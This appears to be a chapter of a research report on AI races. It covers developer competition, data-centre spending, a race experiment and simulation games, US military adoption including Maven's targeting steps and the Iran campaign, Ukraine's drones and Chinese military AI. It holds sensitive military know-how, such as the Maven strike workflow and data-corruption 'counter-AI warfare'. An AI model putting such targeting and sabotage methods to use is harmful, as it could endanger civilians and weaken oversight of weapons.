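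So far, no single developer has come to dominate the market for models. By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Customers have also switched suppliers. In Ramp's payment data, OpenAI surged in early 2023 but stopped gaining in late 2025, and Anthropic overtook it during 2026. Many businesses pay more than one supplier, which makes it easier to drop one.

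Open-weight models also limit how long a leading developer can charge high prices, because customers have a free alternative within months, although they still have to pay for computers to run it. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale in early December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

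These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than customers or competitors knew. American chip controls may also put Chinese developers further behind.

Economies of scale have had a clearer effect further up the supply chain, in cloud computing and chips, which a few companies still dominate. The evidence for lasting concentration is therefore much stronger for computing power than for AI models.

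### What the spending shows

The largest technology companies appear to be racing to build data centres. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported that the spending has pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in.

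Some chief executives have cited fear of falling behind as a reason to invest in AI. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

Such statements are stronger evidence than poll answers because these companies have committed the money, but they still don't show that rivals caused the spending. Pichai also argued that data centres last a long time and that Alphabet could find other uses for them, which would be a good reason for even a monopolist to build. If customers are waiting for computing power, a company that builds too little loses sales even if it has no competitors. All four companies also saw demand for AI grow at the same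 time, so they would probably have raised their spending together without watching each other.

A company would show evidence of fear if it raised its budget soon after a competitor did, with no change in its own orders, or if it kept building while its existing data centres stood partly empty. Allen raises the related question of whether customers' use of language models can justify the investment, and thinks heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough.

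How much the companies should fear coming second depends on what they are competing for. In the race models, the prize goes mostly to whoever finishes first. A cloud company in second place can still rent out its computers at a profit, so it has only a moderate reason to hurry when competing for cloud customers. Zuckerberg's remark is about superintelligence. If executives believe that the first company to reach it will take nearly everything, they may reasonably spend far more than their present customers could ever repay.

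## Experiments and simulation games: how people behave when a rival may get ahead

Nobody can observe how much Alphabet would have spent on data centres if Microsoft and Meta did not exist. Experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of a rival, because researchers decide who faces one. If they randomly assign people to compete or work alone, the two groups should on average be equally cautious, informed and greedy, so a large difference in behaviour must come from the rival. In the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*, only *R* would differ between the groups. Few experiments on AI have this design, and the one that most resembles a technology race has no group without a rival.

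### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their main analysis covers 338, because many of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company in a technological race against one anonymous, randomly matched competitor. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. They then saw both choices and the state of the race. They could not negotiate.

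In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who always chose it. Where the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk. Losers faced no setback.

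The table shows a player's average earnings in points when both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk of a setback was 60 or 90 percent, two players who could trust each other would do best to stay Safe. But a player could also cheat, and one Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win by half a step against a rival who always chose Safe. With a 60 percent maximum, that one choice carried only a 6.7 percent risk of a setback and raised the player's average score from 59 points to about 103.

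### How players responded to their rivals

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

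The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how people played. The groups took part on different dates, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The lower risk may therefore not be the only reason the 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in the analyses that adjust for nationality and other traits.

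The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In an analysis that also accounted for the state of the race, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 70 percent.

Part of this pattern may arise because some pairs played more riskily than others from the start. The preregistered analysis allows for such differences. In that analysis, the effect of a rival's Unsafe choice on a player who had just chosen Safe was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A player who copies an Unsafe move may also be retaliating or imitating, rather than acting out of fear of losing.

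The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis excludes the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of a lead is a slight increase in the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

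In this game, the effect of being ahead or behind is hard to separate from a player's general willingness to take risks. A player can get a full step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival, so players who habitually take risks tend to be ahead. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

The experiment also cannot show how much Unsafe play was due to rivalry, because nobody played alone. Unsafe earned players an extra 1.4 points per round whatever the rival did, a small *B* next to the much larger prize for winning. But contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review support the general idea that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize.

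The stakes were also low. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, so a setback cost them only a few pounds. A board that gambles on untested AI may lose the company, and it has lawyers and shareholders to answer to. It can also try to slow the race by negotiating with competitors or asking for regulation, whereas these players had no means of stopping it.

### What the evolutionary model adds

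Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explore which strategies would survive over time. Each of its 100 players uses one of four strategies. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and the rest copy their rival's last move, with some opening with Safe and others with Unsafe. Players compare earnings and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earned more, but they occasionally change strategy at random.

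When players strongly prefer the better-paid strategy, the most successful one depends on the maximum risk:

- At 10 percent, it is to choose Unsafe always.
- At 60 percent, it is to open with Unsafe and then copy.
- At 90 percent, it is to open with Safe and then copy.

Players who always choose Safe do badly at every level, because an opponent who opens with Unsafe and then copies their moves takes a half-step lead, returns to Safe and wins at little risk. In this model, early aggression can therefore benefit even a player who plays safely afterwards.

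The result at 90 percent depends on the odd rule that a setback hurts only the winner. A copier who opens with Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind, but averages 16.6 points to the winner's 11.8, because most winners who always choose Unsafe suffer a setback. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster also hurts the losers.

The model also predicts poorly how often people take risks. With strong imitation, it predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90 percent, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. To match the data better, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation nearly random, so that a strategy earning 10 points more attracts an imitator 52.5 percent of the time instead of 50. They also chose the four strategies after seeing how people played, so the match is not independent evidence.

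### Surveys about a rival's weapons

Survey experiments on military AI more often vary the weapon than the rival. For instance, *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' views of autonomous weapons depend on how error-prone they believe the weapons to be. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which some respondents read about a terrorist group as the enemy and others about an aggressive state. The type of enemy did not significantly affect support for the weapons, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did. An aggressive state is not necessarily ahead in AI, so the result is weak evidence about how people behave in an AI race.

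*AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons made respondents more supportive of developing them. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to such weapons. But an ally's weapons are not a threat, so if news about allies has this effect, people may also see other countries' choices as a sign that the weapons are useful or acceptable. Competition did not change respondents' support for global cooperation to limit AI in war, so some people may want their country to keep up while also wanting an agreement that would make this unnecessary.

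Horowitz found in 2016 that international competition could raise Americans' support for autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that nearly every question frames the issue somehow, and that many people have no settled opinion. Carpenter's objection is strong when such a survey is used to measure the level of support for the weapons, but it matters less when the survey compares two randomly assigned wordings. Even then, the difference in responses may reflect a persuasive argument more than a sense of danger.

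Polls suggest that support for military AI could rise considerably when a rival is developing it. In a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 percent to 45 percent if adversaries were developing it. A Gallup poll found 48 percent of Americans against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent in favour, but opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). However, mentioning an adversary in the question can itself influence how people answer.

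Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most have long careers behind them, and future generals and admirals will come from their ranks. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a peer adversary. The survey randomly varied nine features of each scenario, including which other country had adopted the technology (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

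Lushenko expected officers to trust the AI more if an adversary also used it, but the main findings concern the technology's purpose, precision, human control, effectiveness and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones. The design could not have shown the full effect of rivalry, because every scenario included a peer adversary and named another country that had the technology.

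Trusting AI is also different from deciding to adopt it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported a separate experiment at the same colleges. Officers supported some battlefield AI more than they trusted it. Those who thought other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow also tended to trust AI more. But the experiment did not assign that belief at random, so enthusiasm for AI could just as easily lead an officer to talk of an arms race.

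None of these surveys puts a minister or procurement chief in charge of a budget and varies only what the rival has. They also focus on weapons, but *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) points out that fully autonomous lethal systems are an edge case among military uses of AI. A general who would want to match China's drones might feel no pressure to match its software for ordering spare parts.

### Experts who play governments and companies

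Simulation games let players bargain, spy and go to war, which the race experiment did not allow. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped to design. At least 39 sessions included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In the usual game, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team picks two policy actions of almost any kind and decides what AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's, and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, using dice and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced AI in the game would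 change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that deploys it has to roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

In the simulation games, companies almost always raced when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players sometimes agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended without catastrophe.

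This behaviour is striking because the players knew the risks, but the game's approaching end may have encouraged it. Sessions lasted between four and five hours on average, and a team that waited on the last turn might never have seen its AI work, whereas a real company could deploy a year later and still profit. The rules and the facilitators may also have encouraged several other patterns.

| What recurred | What may have encouraged it |
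|---|---|
| Governments reacted late to new problems | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and made AI advance faster than they themselves expected |
| At least one party usually broke an agreement to slow down | In some games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to defect |
| China took over its companies more easily than the United States did | Facilitators made American nationalisation pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress |
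| The side that was behind attacked the leader in quite a few games | Every team had military and cyber power to use, and the game was about to end |

The game is even weaker evidence about who gains power from a race, because it starts with power already concentrated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a few companies and their governments have far more say over AI than anyone else, but the standard game leaves out players without advanced AI research, who had little to do in early trials. The game is more informative about relations between companies and governments. When American companies in the game partnered with their government, the companies often kept control of the final decision to deploy.

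Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of them. For the paper, three facilitators each listed what they remembered, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them group their answers. The results are mostly phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games", not counts. These three facilitators also designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, so their expectations could have shaped the results at every stage.

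Players also brought their own ideas of how leaders behave. Those who played China tended to be at least as careful about safety as those who played the United States. But most players were American or European and felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, so their choices are better evidence of what Western AI specialists expect the Chinese government to do than of what it would do.

A more informative experiment would randomly assign experienced officials to games with or without a rival country close behind in AI, and have independent observers record every decision. If officials deployed untested systems just as quickly when no rival was close, rivalry could not be the main reason for their haste.

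## Observed use by armed forces and intelligence agencies

Researchers can use orders, deadlines and delivery dates to compare the reasons officials gave with what they then did, though they cannot observe how the same officials would have acted that year without a rival. The American record for 2026 is unusually useful because the Pentagon ordered its staff to adopt AI quickly and then used AI in a war.

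### Rivalry as the stated reason for speed

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future". He told staff that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

Hegseth wrote that the United States was already ahead, but he named no rival country and did not estimate how close any rival was. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, so his argument for accepting more risk makes sense only if the American lead is small or shrinking.

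President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on June 5. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he complained that competitors had kept deploying military AI while "undue bureaucracy" slowed American adoption. But he also gave reasons that would apply without any competitor, such as protecting soldiers and making strikes more precise to reduce civilian harm. He therefore appealed to both *B* and *R* in the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*.

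Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that new models from several suppliers would reach staff quickly. He also told them to ensure that no company could switch off or secretly alter a system that American forces depend on. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, which is sensible because the case for adopting AI quickly depends on what rivals actually have.

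In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This answer reveals little about motives because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, it could come from a state that would pause if its rival paused or from one that would race regardless.

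### Thirty days, a board and seven projects

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach staff within 30 days of public release. This speed was to become a main purchasing criterion.

Adding new suppliers has taken much longer. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. In June 2026, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms kept Claude off the platform.

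These delays are only indirect evidence about the 30-day target, because a new supplier's product needs security approval before it can handle sensitive data, and updating an approved product should be quicker. A proper test would count the days between the public release of each new version of Gemini and its appearance on GenAI.mil.

Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the department's research chief. The board can waive the department's own rules but not laws passed by Congress. Air University, an Air Force institution, quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks".

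The board lowers *C*, the expense and effort of adoption, but some of that effort guards against faults. If the board waives a test that would have found a fault, soldiers may discover it later in combat, and the harm may outweigh the expense and effort saved.

Hegseth also chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. Each had to give its users a first demonstration within six months.

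| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep American forces ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
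| Project Grant | Deterrence relies less on fixed postures and more on changing pressure |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get commercial AI models at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | The department develops a standard way to build AI agents for office work |

GenAI.mil has the clearest public results, but it opened a month before Hegseth signed the strategy. By September 2026, about half a million of its 1.7 million users were using generative AI nearly every day, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The number of near-daily users, about one in six of the department's personnel, is the better measure of adoption.

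Official counts can also conflict. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported a senior official's claim that GenAI.mil had drawn more than 2 million users in one week. That exceeds the total Mazol gave for the whole period since the platform opened, so the officials must have used different dates or definitions.

A shortage of computing power may soon limit the use of AI more than rules do. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, told a conference held by Harper's publication that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". The department cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to fund secure ones.

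### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for finding and attacking targets. It grew out of Project Maven, and the data-analysis company Palantir builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an attack proceeds:

1. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024.
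2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A human analyst checks the label.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
5. A user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Drones or satellites show the result.

Analysts previously did this work with eight or nine separate systems and copied information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

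Maven gained language models in late 2024, when Palantir added Claude. They let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible plans. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the combined system can read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes.

### The campaign against Iran

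The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Most publicly available numbers therefore come from researchers and from officials speaking in other settings. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives figures for how many targets the military could process.

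| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | CSIS |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Targets struck | CSIS |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | The White House |
| Under 100 a day at first, 1,000 with computer vision, 5,000 with Claude as well | Targets processed | An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
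| About 20 people matching a team of over 2,000 | Staff choosing targets in Army exercises | An assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 |

The strike figures are consistent, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is an average of 342 a day. But the military could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, about 15 times as many as it struck, so the pace of the campaign probably depended more on the supply of aircraft and missiles, or on commanders' decisions, than on the software. Planners usually prepare the first day's targets long before a war, so Maven may have contributed less to the opening strikes than to the later ones.

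The number of targets struck measures the campaign's effort rather than its results. Judging whether Maven improved results would require knowing how many targets were genuine, how much each strike weakened Iran and how many civilians died, and then comparing the campaign with a similar one without Maven. No such comparison exists. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but brought no strategic success, and compares the strike totals with the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

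#### The school in Minab

On the first day, an American missile struck a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Klare puts the deaths at over 170, most of them children. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a US media report on the attack on an Iranian primary school. According to American officials cited in that report, the building had once belonged to a military base. American intelligence analysts noticed in 2019 that its use had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. The report also says that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated images, poor intelligence and overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied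 that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations could be true, because trusting software to catch a mistake it was not built to catch is a human error. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so AI's exact role remains uncertain.

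Speed makes such errors more frequent even if the software is at least as accurate as people. Suppose that one target file in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and gets past reviewers. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would make one mistake every ten days on average, while a force that strikes 1,000 would make one every day. Reviewers would also have less time for each file unless there were more of them.

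Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A failure connected with AI thus led to further adoption. Using AI this way could work, since computers are well suited to comparing old records with new images.

#### Whether the war sped up adoption

Mazol said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war, but it is not clear evidence that conflict drives adoption, because Maven was already growing this fast. Palantir claims that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 50,000 users in January would have become about 126,000 in September without any war.

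The war may still have prevented a slowdown, since growth rates usually fall as a product spreads. Orders from senior officials also contributed to Maven's spread. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

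Iran was not ahead of the United States in AI. The war made Maven more useful, which raised *B*, but it gave the Pentagon little reason to fear a better Iranian version.

### Ambition and capacity

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He uses autonomous drones as his main example because they face nearly all of these obstacles, while software such as Maven avoids many of the industrial ones.

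The Replicator programme shows that rivalry can fail to produce adoption. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and one office managed the Switchblade's aircraft while another managed its munition.

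Armies can also keep using a technology that does not work. From 2014, the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which were meant to act as extra eyes for the pilots. Units began going to war without their Shadows because they had better ways to find targets. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, and anyone who measured adoption by counting units with drones would have judged it a success. In 2021, the Army named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

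Both cases fit Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in which reorganising can be harder than paying for equipment. Fear of a rival raises *R*, but it does not remove the need to retrain pilots or build battery factories. The United States limits the use of Chinese components in its weapons, and Steckler quotes one manufacturer's estimate that building drones there costs 100 times as much.

One exception is SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees. In summer 2025 it won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. The company's engineers copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone. In this case, a strong military learned directly from a weaker enemy without needing a large budget or a large supplier.

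Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would reduce most of the obstacles, but perhaps too late to matter. He does not want the Pentagon to remove all of them now. He recommends modernising testing and oversight instead of cutting them, because soldiers will not rely on systems they distrust.

The Pentagon's oversight of AI has not kept up with its ambitions. The Government Accountability Office found that the division responsible for safe and lawful AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

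These problems began before Hegseth's strategy, so his talk of a race cannot have caused all of them. But the strategy set deadlines for delivering models, sharing data and hiring technical staff, and none for filling the oversight posts.

### Ukraine

Ukraine faces a kind of threat that American planners have not experienced. Its forces use roughly 9,000 drones a day, and its factories make hundreds of thousands a month. Skilled factory workers earn $500 to $700 a month, about a tenth of American wages, and manufacturers can buy cheap Chinese parts.

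Even there, leaders were slow to adopt some useful technologies. Senior officers at first resisted small drones that a pilot steers through a video link, and later resisted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because both seemed primitive. Steckler reports that Russia gained an early advantage before demands from front-line units overcame these doubts. This is some of the best evidence for *R* in the military cases, because a rival's use of a tool changed the minds of people who had rejected it.

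When Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, AI guidance can keep the drone on course. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. A 2025 CSIS study that Steckler cites estimated that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

If a drone costs $500 and 15 percent arrive, each arrival costs about $3,300. If the module raises the price to $800 and the share that arrive to 75 percent, each arrival costs about $1,070. Ukraine would want the module even if Russia had no AI, because jamming alone makes it worth buying. Ukraine is therefore responding to an enemy, but not necessarily to that enemy's lead in AI.

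Ukrainian forces have also chosen simpler solutions when these worked, such as fibre-optic cables, which defeat jamming without any AI. Nearly all their drones still need a human pilot, and the head of The Fourth Law has called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, "overstated". Armies under direct threat seem to choose whatever is cheap and works soon, which may not be the most advanced technology.

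### China and the limits of secrecy

The Chinese government justifies its plans much as the American government does, by citing the other country's progress as a reason to hurry. In its 2019 defence white paper, it accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and warned that China's own forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Its 2021 five-year plan called for the armed forces to develop machinery, information technology and "intelligent" systems together.

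Procurement records give firmer evidence because they show what the People's Liberation Army tried to buy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They estimated that the army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the buying was for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare and autonomous vehicles. A 2025 study from the same university examined 2,857 AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. China, like the United States, now buys much of its military AI from commercial suppliers.

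In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from the models of two US companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train their own defence systems. The finding comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It suggests that a commercial lead in AI is hard to turn into an exclusive military lead, because rivals can use a public model's outputs to train their own. However, the papers and patents are records of research and do not show that any military unit regularly uses the resulting systems.

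Rivalry can also produce defences against AI. Steckler mentions reports that Chinese soldiers train for "counter-AI warfare", in which they corrupt an enemy's data or exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. A military that does this well might have less need to match every American system.

Secrecy makes it almost impossible to compare the United States and China fairly. The Chinese contracts that are public do not include classified ones, and American user counts come from officials who want to show progress. Neither government publishes how often its AI fails. American press releases and Chinese patents also describe different stages of adoption, so they are not directly comparable.

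The United States has also become less open about its military AI. After Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. The site now names only two leaders, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). A former military official warned that a lack of transparency could lead to misuse.

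Secrecy can also lead rivals to overestimate each other. If American planners cannot see whether a Chinese system works, they may prepare as if it does, and Chinese planners may do the same with American systems. Each country could then be racing to match a capability that the other has only planned. Intelligence agencies are supposed to correct such errors, but their own use of AI is even harder to observe than that of the armed forces.

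### Threat, budget, supplier or leader

The timing of American adoption suggests that leaders and easier access drove it more than threat did. GenAI.mil grew after the department opened it to everyone and told them to use it, rather than after China advanced or a war began, and Maven grew no faster during the Iran war than before it. Threat may still explain why those leaders cared about adoption, since both administrations cited rivals, but neither the strategy nor the memorandum identifies a specific foreign advance as its prompt.

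Funding helped adoption but was not decisive. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget, but Maven already had tens of thousands of users by then, so the budget seems to have followed adoption more than caused it. A lack of dedicated funding hurt Replicator, yet LUCAS succeeded with very little money.

Suppliers have had more influence over which AI the armed forces use, and when. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, so Maven depended on Claude. Emil Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one company and could not easily switch to another. Palantir, which became Maven's main partner after Google left in 2018, has a similar position in software. A government worried about depending on a rival state may therefore come to depend on a domestic company.

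Ukraine is the closest example of a state adopting AI in response to a threat, although cheap labour and parts also made adoption possible. Comparing countries that face the same enemy but have different budgets and suppliers, such as Poland and the Baltic states, could help separate these causes.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Some governments want to limit military AI even while they adopt it. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. In 2023, states asked a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty.

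Such talks are weak evidence that rivals will hold back, because a state gives up almost nothing by joining and can keep developing weapons during them. National policy can also change faster than negotiations progress. In June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered annual reviews after that.

Verification would also be difficult, because a piloted drone may look the same as an autonomous one and could become autonomous through a software update. Each side would have to trust that the other had not installed such an update.

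A state can give up a weapon more easily when it has a substitute. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons but kept its nuclear ones. Fibre-optic cable is a partial substitute for autonomy because it lets a human control a drone despite jamming. But the cable limits the drone's range, so an army that needs to hit more distant targets would still have a reason to use autonomous drones.

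## Observed use for domestic control and foreign influence

Police forces that buy AI to recognise faces in a crowd are usually worried about their own country's citizens. This motive is unusually well documented in China because police departments there publish many of their contracts. Researchers can compare these purchases with the protests that preceded them.

### Protest and facial recognition in China

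*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

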